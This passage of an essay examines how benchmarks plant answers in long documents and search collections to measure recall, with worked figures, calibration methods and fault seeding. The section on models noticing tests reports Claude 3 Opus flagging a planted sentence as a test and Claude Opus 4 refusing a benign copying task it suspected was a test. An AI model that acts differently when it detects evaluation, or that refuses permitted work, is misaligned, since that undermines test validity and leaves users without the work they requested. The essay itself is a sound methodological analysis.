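*Summary of a Haystack*, by Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), generates collections of conversations or news articles in which chosen insights recur across several documents. Given a question, the system has to write a summary that contains the relevant insights and cites the documents where each appears. The coverage score measures how many of the expected insights are in the summary, and the citation score measures how well the cited documents match the right ones. On the combined score, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus got less than 20% when they read a whole collection without a search tool. The researchers estimated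 human performance at 56%.

Because insights are repeated across documents, a model can achieve good coverage without reading every document carefully, but complete citations require careful reading of them all. Suppose an insight appears in six documents and a model has an even chance of noticing it in each. It notices the insight at least once 98% of the time, which is enough to include it in the summary, but it finds all six documents less than 2% of the time.

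*DRBench* plants insights in the files of invented companies, about 11 for each of its 100 tasks. In one task, an agent has to work out how a grocery chain called Lee's Market could use FSMA 204, a US food safety regulation, to win customers' trust. Language models draft the material and people check it, in five stages:

1. A language model invents the company and the employee who is asking.
2. Annotators choose a dated web page on the subject, and a model extracts a relevant insight from it.
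3. A model proposes research questions, and the annotators pick one and refine it.
4. A model writes internal insights that help answer the question, such as the share of sales linked to loyalty accounts. It also writes plausible distractors.
5. A model outlines a file for each insight, such as an email, a chat or a slide deck, inserts the insight, and fills the rest with realistic but irrelevant material.

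The agent searches the files and the web and writes a report as a list of insights. A language model then checks which planted insights the report contains. In a test with 264 insights, this judge agreed with human evaluators more than 91% of the time. The judge can be strict. When the planted insight was that 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024, an agent running on Llama 3.1 405B gave the percentage without the date and got no credit.

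| Agent | How it reached the files | Planted insights in its report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, browser only | Clicking through the company's apps | 1% |
| DRBench's own agent with GPT-4o | Tools that connect to the apps | 13–16% |
| DRBench's own agent with GPT-5 | Tools that connect to the apps | 35–37% |
| DRBench's own agent with GPT-5 | Received all the files directly | 39–40% |
| OpenAI Deep Research with GPT-5 | Received all the files directly | 42% |

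Giving the GPT-5 agent the files directly raised its score by only about two points, so navigating the apps was a small part of its difficulty. No agent recovered the insights from the web. In the Lee's Market task, the company's files don't explain FSMA 204, but the agents searched the web for general phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of the regulation's name.

It's less clear why agents that had all the files still left out about 60% of the insights. They may have overlooked them, or read them but treated other material as more important. The judge checks only the first k + 5 insights in a report, where k is the number planted, so that an agent can't score well by copying out whole files. With 11 planted insights, the limit is 16, and any unplanted insights in the report count towards it.

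### Correct answers that nobody planted

The list of planted items is complete by construction, but it leaves out any correct answers that occur in the background by accident. A model that returns one of these loses precision because the answer isn't in the gold set. Measured recall is still the share of planted items the model found, though this may differ from its recall over all correct answers.

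Measured precision falls as the input gets longer, because the background contains more accidental matches that the answer key omits. If eight items are planted in a background with one accidental match per 100,000 tokens, a model that finds every correct answer and nothing else will score 89% precision on a 100,000-token input and 44% on a million-token input.

| Input length | Accidental matches | Measured precision | True precision |
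|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 8/9, or 89% | 100% |
| 500,000 tokens | 5 | 8/13, or 62% | 100% |
| 1 million tokens | 10 | 8/18, or 44% | 100% |

On a graph, this would look the same as a model that gets worse as its input gets longer. Measured recall stays at 100% unless the scorer cuts off the list of answers. If it marks only the first eight, and the model lists its 18 answers in the order they appear in the input, an average of about 3.6 of those eight will be planted items, and measured recall will also fall to 44%.

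In MRCR, an accidental match would instead change the count. If the background contained an unplanned riddle about cars before the sixth planted one, the sixth car riddle in the conversation would no longer be the one in the answer key, and a model that counted correctly would be marked wrong. A program that builds the conversation from a list of requests can prevent this by checking that no other request asks for the same thing.

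The surest protection against unplanted answers is a background that can't contain one. Some RULER tasks repeat a few sentences about green grass and blue sky as background. Needle Threading marks keys with an asterisk, which can't occur in an ordinary identifier, so only the marked keys meet the rule. Its keys are random, and even an input of 630,000 tokens has only around 10,000 key-value pairs, so the chance that two keys are identical is negligible.

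Benchmark makers who want a natural background can word the needle so unusually that a program can search for it. ONERULER hides its magic numbers in real books, one book per language. When Qwen2.5 7B had to find a magic number in the German book, it answered 1600, the height in metres of the place where a character lives. Nothing in the text describes 1600 as a magic number, so the answer is clearly wrong. If the question had asked only for the numbers in the text, 1600 would have been an accidental match.

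The pizza toppings are riskier because the surrounding text may already recommend some. Graham's essays probably don't, but a collection of restaurant reviews would. A reviewer who writes that nothing beats mushrooms has arguably named a fourth delicious topping, and a search for the words "delicious pizza toppings" would not find that sentence.

Ideas are the hardest to check for, since any paragraph might express one. In Summary of a Haystack, a document could repeat an insight assigned only to other documents, and a system that cited it would lose marks for a correct citation. DRBench's annotators spot-check the generated files for coherence and contradictions, but these checks wouldn't necessarily catch useful information in the filler. For example, a filler email about deliveries might mention that two suppliers already track every crate, which would help Lee's Market comply with a food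 tracing rule.

DRBench doesn't measure precision against its list of planted insights. The judge ignores any insight that doesn't match one on the list, because the usefulness of such an insight is a matter of opinion and hard to judge automatically. A report with 16 insights, four of which match the 11 planted ones, has a recall of 36%, close to the GPT-5 agent's score. Its true precision could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 12 are useful.

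DRBench reports distractor avoidance instead of precision. This score is 100% minus the percentage of planted distractors that appear in the report. Most of the agents it tests score over 90%, but an agent can do that by reporting very little. The GPT-4o agent avoids about 96% of the distractors but recovers only about one in seven planted insights. An agent can also fill its report with irrelevant details from the filler without losing points.

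Benchmark makers could look for accidental matches by running each question on the background before planting anything in it. Whatever a good model returns is either a mistake or an accidental match, and a person can decide which. For DRBench, where a model writes the filler around each insight, the makers could instead read the unmatched insights in the agents' reports. At 12 per task, one agent would produce 1,200 of them, which would take about ten hours to read at 30 seconds each. The readers would still disagree about which ones were useful, so they would need a stricter rule for what counts as an answer before adding any to the gold set.

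## What a complete answer set lets a benchmark measure

Suppose an agent gives the purchasing manager 30 contracts and adds that it has probably found about 80% of those that expire this year. The manager can't see which contracts are missing, so a reliable estimate would be very useful, but checking it requires knowing how many such contracts there are. The makers of a test with a complete answer set know this total, so they can compare the agent's estimate with its actual recall.

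### Whether agents know how much they have missed

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 survey papers on machine learning. It splits each document into passages, an average of 46 per article and 103 per survey, which form the gold set. The agent receives the topic and the opening summary, and tries to retrieve the passages with up to ten queries in each of ten rounds.

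The search tool scores how close each passage is in meaning to the query and returns every passage that scores above 0.65. For the article on the Maserati MC12, a query about the car's acceleration and weight returned one passage, which scored 0.697. A cut-off of 0.60 would have returned three passages, and a cut-off of 0.70 would have returned none. The recall figures therefore depend partly on the cut-off, which the researchers chose after trying these three values with one model.

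GPT-oss-20b had the best average on Wikipedia, finding 42.5% of the passages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best on the surveys, finding 29.2%. Both agents worked from a list that showed each retrieved passage once. With a full log of their queries and results, repeats included, they found only 30.2% and 19.1%. Agents with the full log soon began to repeat similar queries. All six models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably find more.

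Because the researchers had the complete list, they could also show the agent an outline of the document with a marker at each missing passage. The outline raised Qwen3-235B's recall on Wikipedia from 41.0% to 57.6%, the highest of any model. The model still missed more than two fifths of the passages, since the markers didn't show what belonged in the gaps.

To test the models' estimates, Kim, Lee and colleagues did not use the agents' own searches. They drew random subsets of each document's passages, from nearly none to nearly all, and asked every model what share of the document each subset contained. They then applied conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next estimate:

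1. Take n subsets for which the true share, c, is known. For Wikipedia, n was 297.
2. Get the model's estimate, ĉ, for each subset and record the error, |c − ĉ|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.1 and n = 297, this is the 269th. Call this error q̂.
4. For a new subset, report the interval from ĉ − q̂ to ĉ + q̂.

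If the new subset comes from the same source as the other 297, its error is equally likely to take any of the 298 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 269 is 269/298, or 90.3%, so the interval contains the true share at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the model's estimates are, because larger errors widen the interval.

The intervals were very wide. In the table, R² compares the raw estimates with always guessing the average share. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than that guess, and a negative value is worse.

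| Model (Wikipedia) | Half-width of the interval, q̂ | R² of the raw estimates | Highest possible lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.38 | 0.43 | 62% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.46 | 0.08 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | −0.53 | 44% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.57 | −0.38 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | −1.55 | 26% |

If GPT-oss-120b estimates that it has 70% of an article, the interval runs from 32% to 100%. A program that always answered 50% would have a half-width of about 0.45, because the true shares are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Only GPT-oss-120b does clearly better. Gemini 2.0 Flash often estimated that a subset was almost complete when it held very little.

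The interval also gives a rule for when to stop searching. The user sets a target share, δ, and the agent stops when

ĉ − q̂ ≥ δ.

With a target of 50%, GPT-oss-120b would stop once its estimate reached 88%. But no estimate can exceed 100%, so its lower bound can never exceed 62%. If a user wanted 80% of the passages, the agent would never get a signal to stop and would continue until it ran out of queries.

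Kim, Lee and colleagues have not tested the rule in live searches, where the 90% figure may not hold. That figure is an average over all subsets, but the rule acts only on high estimates, where an overconfident model does the most harm. The agent also makes a new estimate every round and stops at the first one that is high enough, so a single large overestimate can end the search too early.

Real searches also differ from random subsets, as the researchers acknowledge. An agent tends to find the easy passages first and then get stuck, so it may miss whole sections, while a random subset usually includes something from every section. Because the calibration and test subsets appear to come from the same 120 articles, the results are weak evidence of coverage on a new article. On the open web, nobody could recalibrate the intervals without first building a complete answer set for similar tasks.

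An agent can achieve perfect recall in SeekerGym and still miss an important part of the topic. The gold set is complete for the passages of one article, but the article's editors may have left out something important, and a sensible query about it would return nothing. SeekerGym reduces this risk by using articles that many other Wikipedia pages link to.

The task is also easier than ordinary searching in one respect, because the search tool returns only passages from the gold set. Everything the agent retrieves is correct, so it never has to apply a membership rule or reject a distractor. An empty result also suggests that the article may not cover that point, whereas a web search nearly always returns something.

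### Where a search went wrong

A recall figure doesn't explain why an agent missed something. Qwen3-235B found nothing in the articles on the Chinese politicians Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng because its provider's content filter had blocked every request. Researchers need to examine the steps of a search to find such causes, and labelled documents help them do so.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, all with the same search tool. For each question, the benchmark's labels mark an average of 2.9 of the evidence documents as gold, which means that the document is enough to work out the answer. The researchers sorted every failure into one of two groups:

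- **Retrieval gap:** the agent's searches never returned a gold document.
- **Utilization gap:** they returned at least one, but the agent answered wrongly or not at all.

The six agents answered between 38% and 74% of the questions correctly. Retrieval gaps made up 52 to 64% of the failures for five agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. These shares depend on whether unfinished runs count as failures. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer in 38% of its runs, mostly because its input had filled up, and it had often retrieved a gold document by then. Without those runs, retrieval gaps fall from 57% of its failures to 39%.

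The results give little support for letting an agent search for longer, which a developer might try if they knew only that it was often wrong. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent, made a median of 14 searches per question, compared with 33 for the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b. Incorrect runs were already about two to three times as long as correct ones, and between 77% and 94% of search steps, depending on the agent, brought in no new evidence.

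Better searching can't fix every failure either. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the labelled evidence and no search tool, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. The failures on the other 12.5% came from the labels, the scoring or GPT-4o's use of the evidence.

Missing labels can distort this diagnosis. A correct matching label is enough to show that an agent retrieved the evidence, but concluding that it never did requires that no label is missing. If an agent found the answer on an unlabelled page and misread it, the failure would count as a retrieval gap, and the developer would try to improve the agent's searching when the problem was its reading.

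Kochergin and Konovalov, who found many such unlabelled answers on RECOR, also checked how much these changed a study's conclusions about when models decline to answer. When they replaced the labels derived from the gold list with labels from a model that had read the retrieved text, 75 of 258 comparisons changed direction or statistical significance.

The results of Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the problem is smaller on BrowseComp-Plus. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. If a share h of the second group had retrieved the answer on an unlabelled page and used it as often as the first group did, the second group would have been right at least 0.738h of the time. So h could be at most 0.022/0.738, or 3%.

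This bound depends on its assumption. An unlabelled page might mention the answer only in passing, and if agents used such pages a fifth as often, h could be as high as 15%. The calculation also excludes questions on which no agent retrieved a gold document, and some of these may have the worst labels.

The finer parts of the diagnosis are less certain. In 55 to 67% of each agent's retrieval gaps, the agent found no labelled evidence, and the researchers infer that it was searching in the wrong area. But it may have found unlabelled pages about some of the clues. BrowseComp-Plus has far more pages that could support a clue than pages that could supply the answer, and *From Crawled to Published* (2025) left the benchmark's distractors out of its own test because it could not verify that they contribute nothing.

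Measurements of utilization gaps have their own errors. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) describes gold documents that do not contain the answer, so an agent could retrieve a gold document and still not have the answer. The search tool also shows only an excerpt of up to 512 tokens from each document. If the answer was outside the excerpt and the agent never opened the document, Liu, Zhu and colleagues' method would still count it as retrieved.

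They repeated the analysis on the open web with 200 questions and four agents. There were no labels, so a language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer. Retrieval gaps made up 68 to 88% of the failures. Such a judge can assess what an agent found, but it has no list of the evidence the agent missed.

### Taking the evidence away

Labels also let researchers change the collection and see how agents respond. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document labelled as evidence or gold from BrowseComp-Plus and left the distractors, so agents could still search but would find no document labelled as supporting the answer. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

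| Model | No search tool | Search tool, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The models could answer about a quarter of the questions from memory, which is a serious problem for a benchmark meant to test searching. Every model also did worse with a search tool that lacked the evidence than with no search tool.

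The researchers conclude that agents use search largely to confirm their own guesses, and that they search without clear direction when they find no confirmation. They call this intrinsic knowledge dependence. In ordinary searches of the same collection, more than half of the queries used something that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

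A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that the instructions differed. Without search, the models were instructed to make their best educated guess and commit to it, while the default instructions with search were to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that suspected the right answer but found no support for it may therefore have held back. The comparison counts only correct answers, so it can't distinguish models that were misled from models that held back. Giving both groups the same instructions and counting the refusals would settle this.

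Gaps in the labelling can't explain the drop, because any supporting page left in the collection would have raised the agents' scores. The gaps matter more if someone treats each remaining correct answer as proof that the agent answered from memory, because some of the 6.2% may come from unlabelled pages.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the evidence more strictly. For 557 questions about Wikipedia, they deleted every passage from the articles that hold the answers, and any other passage containing an answer's wording. They checked that no deleted answer reached the agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still answered about 37% of the questions correctly, and almost never answered "I don't know". The questions come from older, easier collections than BrowseComp-Plus, which probably explains why the models answered more of them from memory.

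Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions had become unanswerable, so they could also make the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. With this message, three weaker models declined to answer 84% of such questions, up from 24% without it. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) checked their deletions with the search tool itself. They searched for the question, the answer and the original passage, and kept removing passages until no result gave the answer. Every model they tested was only 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to decline a question when its evidence had been removed than when it was present.

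They also left the evidence in place and added up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim. Eight copies overturned 58 to 73% of the answers that agents had previously got right. Most of the damage came from the copies displacing the real source in retrieval. Three agents retrieved the source in 53 to 72% of runs with one false copy, but in only 20 to 31% with eight. This experiment requires a known source and a known false claim, but not a complete list of evidence.

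Removing evidence shows how much a model remembers, but it can't make an old question a fair test of searching. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore uses 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one little-known fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points lower than on the original BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets, 30% and 31%, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research.

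Each question in *LiveBrowseComp* has a single answer and uses the live web, so the benchmark does not need a complete answer set to keep models from answering from memory. This protection is temporary because later models may learn the same facts in training.

### Scoring by program, fresh tests and control over set size

In SeekerGym, a program computes recall by comparing passage numbers, so no language model has to judge the results. A program can do the same with an incomplete list, as long as the list is fixed and every item has a clear identifier. But only with a complete list can it safely count every returned item that isn't on the list as an error. If the list is incomplete, a person or a model has to judge those items, as a language model does for AstaBench's content-based queries.

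A benchmark with a complete answer list still needs a judge if agents can word an answer in many ways. LiveBrowseComp has one short answer per question, but it uses a language model to decide whether a response matches that answer.

Fresh tests depend on a program that can produce them. PhantomWiki can generate a new population, its articles and the answers in minutes. For LiveBrowseComp, an annotator had to research and write each question, three people had to attempt it, and others had to check the evidence. If every question has one answer, a generator only has to get that answer right. Exhaustive tasks need a new complete answer set for every new test, and construction supplies one without another search. The makers of these tests don't want fixed questions, because models can learn them.

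Benchmark designers can control how many relevant documents each query has only if the answer sets are complete. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) uses a generated collection of 50,000 documents in which a rule determines relevance, and every test query has exactly two relevant documents. That number would be wrong if a query had a third relevant document that wasn't listed.

In the expense claims example, a researcher could double the 24 correct answers by having the program change the receipt field from "yes" to "no" in 24 more claims over $100 and rewrite those emails. There would still be 300 emails of about the same length, so if an agent's recall fell, the larger number of answers would be the likely cause. In a natural collection, a question with 48 answers would probably differ from one with 24 in other ways, such as how clearly the documents state the relevant facts. And if the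 gold sets were missing answers, the researcher couldn't be sure which question had more.

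## Whether constructed items are as hard to find as natural ones

Suppose a benchmark's makers write 20 contracts that expire this year and mix them into a company's archive, and an agent finds 15 of them. Its recall on the planted contracts is 75%. The company's purchasing manager wants to know what share of the real expiring contracts the agent would find. The 75% is a good estimate of that only if the planted contracts are about as hard to find as the real ones.

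Contracts written for a test might repeat the words of the question, look out of place in the archive, or state the expiry date once where a real contract has two amendments. Some of these differences make an item easier to find and others make it harder, so calling a test "realistic" or "unrealistic" is little help in judging its difficulty. Changing one property at a time and measuring the effect on scores is more useful.

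Changing the number of planted items can easily change their positions too, which affects how hard they are to find. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model retrieved every needle 25% of the time with four needles and 85% with eight. Adding needles shouldn't make the task easier, but the program had put more of the eight needles near the end of the input, where they were easier to retrieve. The researchers threw the result out and fixed the positions, and retrieval then succeeded in 30 out of 30 cases at lengths up to 28,000 tokens. Kamradt's spacing rule also moves the needles when their number changes.

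### Words shared with the question

A question about delicious pizza toppings repeats words from the planted sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this overlap. One of its planted sentences mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, scored 99.3% on short inputs but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, where most of the others fell below half of their short-input scores. Scores dropped much less with length when the question repeated words from the planted sentence.

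Another difference, besides the missing words, is that the model has to know the museum is in Helsinki. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber of Chroma point out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require such outside knowledge. GPT-4o evidently had the knowledge, since it answered nearly everything correctly on short inputs. On long inputs, it lost the ability to connect that knowledge to a sentence it had no verbal cue to look for.

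Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles that answer the same question about Paul Graham's essays, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", but vary in how similar they are to it. They measured the similarity with five embedding models, and it ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 is the highest possible. They did the same with a question about research papers. Across 18 models, eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, scores fell faster with input length when the needle was less similar to the question. The better models handled all the needles well in short inputs, and the needle's position made no notable difference.

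Before planting anything, Hong and colleagues also searched the background with each question and read the top ten results to make sure none answered it. This is a sensible check for accidental matches, although an answer in unusual wording could rank below the top ten.

The models in both studies are now old. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has NoLiMa scores from November 2026, but only for two small models. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task at the same lengths, they fell less, from 86.4% to 77.0% and from 85.2% to 75.4% respectively. So the effect persists in small models, but we can infer little from these figures about how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

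Real contracts fall between the two extremes. Some have a line headed "expiry date", and others say the agreement shall remain in force until 31 October. A benchmark's makers could measure how many words a sample of real contracts shares with the question, then write their own contracts to match.

### Whether the item fits its surroundings

A planted sentence, or "needle," about pizza in a collection of essays on startups might be easy to find because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on questions about whole novels, lists this among the weaknesses of needle tests.

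In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues tested the idea with invented biographies. Their benchmark hides one person's biography among many others and asks for a detail such as the person's hobby. They then replaced only the other biographies with Paul Graham's essays. The best small model they tested, a version of Qwen2.5-7B for long inputs, did better with the essays in every comparison. The gap was 7.9 points for retrieving one detail, and 28.3 and 88.9 points on harder tasks.

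The 88.9-point gap is large, but the swap changed two things at once. A planted biography blends in among other biographies, and it also has hundreds of competitors that mention somebody's hobby. Graham's essays contain no such competitors. Separating the two effects would require a background of biographies that don't mention hobbies, or essays with other people's hobbies scattered through them.

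Hong and colleagues hid two kinds of needle, one about research papers and one about writing, in both essays and research papers. In the essays, models found the needles about research papers significantly more often, as the oddness theory predicts. In the research papers, there was hardly any difference between the two kinds. Hong and colleagues conclude that the effect is not uniform and that two topics are too few to generalise from.

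Their own measurements suggest a simpler explanation, because the research-paper needles were also closer to their question, with similarities of 0.521 to 0.829. In the essays, these needles had the advantages of being out of place and worded closely to their question. In the research papers, the writing needles were out of place but the research-paper needles were worded more closely to their question, so the two advantages could have cancelled out. The same two effects would then explain both results.

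An earlier comparison found no difference between two backgrounds. In *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning*, Agrawal, Dang and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace Graham's essays with BBC news articles, which exist in many languages. They checked the swap in English with GPT-4. McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where a model succeeds with one background and fails with the other, gave a p-value of 1.0. Their needle was a "special magic number" for a city, which is unrelated to both the articles and the essays. The result suggests that the choice between unrelated backgrounds doesn't matter, at least for GPT-4, but leaves open whether a related background would make the needle harder to find.

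The structure of the background also affects how hard a needle is to find. When Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each background, all 18 models did better. This is surprising, because a needle should stand out more when it interrupts a coherent argument, and the researchers don't know why it happens. Real archives are made of coherent documents, so a test that uses jumbled sentences is probably a little too easy.

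Yang and colleagues noticed that several of their small models retrieved dates of birth more reliably than hobbies or other details in words. Many needle tests ask for magic numbers, which would make such models look better than they are. A contract's expiry date is also a number, so this matters less to the purchasing manager than to someone looking for complaints.

### Near misses and how densely they occur

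An archive of contracts is full of near misses, such as a contract that expires next January or one that expired last year. Hong and colleagues wrote four near misses for the question about the classmate's best writing advice, including advice from a professor and the classmate's *worst* advice. Adding one near miss lowered scores, adding all four lowered them further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Yang and colleagues kept the length and task fixed, varied only the density of competing details, and also found lower scores at higher densities.

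Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, ran stricter experiments on more recent models. In one task, the model has to search a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings for five in a row that are in alphabetical order. A program guarantees that the list contains only one such run. The researchers then added eight near misses, each in order except for one swapped pair in the middle, and either scattered them through the list or put them next to the correct run. They also built a version from the words of real documents.

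| Words in the list | Model (high reasoning) | No near misses added | Near misses scattered | Near misses beside the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| Random strings | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Random strings | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |
| Real documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 49% | 93% |
| Real documents | GPT-5.4 | 36% | 36% | 68% |
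| Real documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 11% | 56% |

With random strings, eight scattered near misses were enough to wipe out the best model's score, and moving the same eight next to the target restored it. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster is a distinctive region that the model can spot and then examine closely. The placement of planted items therefore matters as much as their content. If a company files its contracts by year, the real ones are already clustered, and scattering 20 contracts written for the benchmark at random could make them harder to find than the real ones.

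The near misses did far less harm in the lists of real words. This doesn't prove that natural text made the difference, because the real documents also have target runs of six to ten words instead of five, and inputs of up to 365,000 tokens instead of about 128,000. Still, results in the top half of the table are a very poor guide to those in the bottom half.

Jain and Velingker made two other changes that left the correct answer the same. First, they shortened the strings to fit 60,000 into the same number of tokens, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10% (with a higher output limit than in the table). Second, in another task, they asked for *all* the runs that met a condition instead of any one of them, although only one did. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 93% to 59% and GPT-5.4 from 95% to 93%. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only because it had refused to answer some of the simpler questions.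 For some models, a request for a complete list is therefore harder in itself, and a test that asks for one known item will overestimate their ability to produce complete lists.

### Blurred rules, duplicates and old versions

The alphabetical task is hard even though its rule is unambiguous. An unambiguous rule helps a model judge whether an item qualifies, but doesn't help it find the item. Natural rules are often ambiguous, as the debatable answers in QUEST showed, so a model can misjudge the items it finds as well as miss others.

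None of these experiments makes the rule vaguer while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this with the housing association's letters by asking one group of agents for all complaints and another for all letters that ask the association to put something right, then comparing how often each group returns the plain complaints that satisfy both rules. If the vaguer wording lowers recall on those letters, a test with a sharp rule overstates what an agent would find under a vague one.

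Most planted items also appear exactly once, whereas a real contract may exist as a draft, a signed copy and a scan, with an amendment that changes the date. Copies make the item easier to find, because the agent only has to notice one, but old versions can mislead the agent, much as copies of a false claim did in *EchoSpec*.

There is little other evidence on conflicting versions. One of Hong and colleagues' near misses is outdated advice, which the writer used to think was the best, "but not anymore". Models gave this answer less often than the classmate's worst advice or a tip from high school. Unlike an old draft of a contract, however, this advice is explicitly marked as out of date. Hong and colleagues also tested models on long chat histories, including questions about facts that had changed during the chat. Models generally did better on these than on questions about the timing of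 events or about several conversations at once. But nobody asked the same questions with the old facts removed, so it remains unknown how much an old version lowers accuracy.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters and adds a second needle that either agrees with common knowledge or contradicts it. When it contradicts common knowledge, the text conflicts with what the model learned in training. The manager instead has two documents that disagree with each other. The makers of a contract test could reproduce that problem by giving each written contract an earlier draft with a different date.

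### When a model notices the test

In March 2024, Anthropic's prompt engineer Alex Albert described a needle test in which he had asked Claude 3 Opus about pizza toppings, as VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it*. Claude returned the planted sentence about figs, prosciutto and goat cheese, then added that it seemed out of place among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. It suggested that someone had inserted the sentence as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention", as quoted by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. Albert wrote that he had never seen a language model do this, according to *Entrepreneur*.

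The remark doesn't prove that the oddness helped Claude find the sentence, since the question already mentioned pizza toppings. In an exhaustive task, though, a model that notices odd items could return every document that looks out of place and score well without applying the membership rule.

A model that notices a test can also score lower. In 2025, Hong and colleagues asked models to copy long strings of repeated words with one word changed. Claude Opus 4 declined to copy one string, saying in part that the request might be a test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted material. It refused 2.89% of these tasks, for various reasons, and the researchers excluded refusals from the scores.

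Two anecdotes can't establish how often models identify planted items, but a benchmark's makers could measure this. They could give a model the archive with the 20 planted contracts and ask which documents were added, without mentioning expiry dates. In an archive of 1,000 contracts, random guesses would be right 2% of the time. If the model picked out most of the 20, recall on them would be a poor guide to recall on the real contracts. Inventing the whole archive, as Yang and colleagues did with their biographies, removes the contrast between the items and the background, although a model may still detect that the entire archive is invented.

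### Estimating what a search missed

To estimate how many bugs remain in a program after testing, software engineers can insert some known bugs, let the testers look for bugs of any kind, and assume that they find the same share of both. This method is called fault seeding and is usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM in the early 1970s. Software engineers worked out decades ago that the estimate is wrong if the planted bugs are easier or harder to find than the natural ones.

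Applied to the contracts, the calculation is

estimated natural items = natural items found × (items planted / planted items found)

Suppose a search finds 15 of the 20 planted contracts and 45 real ones. The estimated number of real contracts is 45 × 20/15 = 60, so the search would have missed 15. This method is attractive because it gives an estimate for an archive that nobody has read in full.

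It depends on the assumption that both kinds of contract are equally easy to find. If the search really finds only half of the real contracts, there are 90 of them and it missed 45. The manager would believe that recall was 75% when it was 50%, and would expect a third as many missing contracts as there are. In general, where r_p is the share of planted items found and r_n is the share of natural items found,

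estimated total / true total = r_n / r_p

In the example this is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds.

Planting more contracts doesn't fix this. If the search finds 15 out of 20, then allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the share of written contracts it finds is about 51% to 91%, which puts the number of real contracts between 49 and 88. If it finds 150 out of 200, that number narrows to between 56 and 66. The estimate looks much more precise, but the true figure of 90 is now further outside the range.

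The written contracts are also likely to be too easy to find, because their makers will probably model them on real contracts and can copy only those that somebody has found. Suppose 50 of the 90 real contracts state the date plainly and the search finds 80% of them, while the other 40 have the date in an amendment and the search finds 12.5%. The search then finds 40 plain contracts and 5 with amendments, or 45 in all. If the makers copy that mix, 20 written contracts will include about 18 plain ones and two with amendments. The search should find about 15 of these 20 (0.8 × 18 + 0.125 × 2 = 14.65), and dividing 45 by 15/20 gives the wrong estimate of 60 again. A better plan is to write contracts of each type and estimate each type's total separately, but this works only for the types that the makers know about.

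### Projected weapons at airports

Every day, airports use software to plant stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs in the scans of passengers' baggage, and to record the share that each security officer detects. Many airports send officers with low detection rates for retraining.

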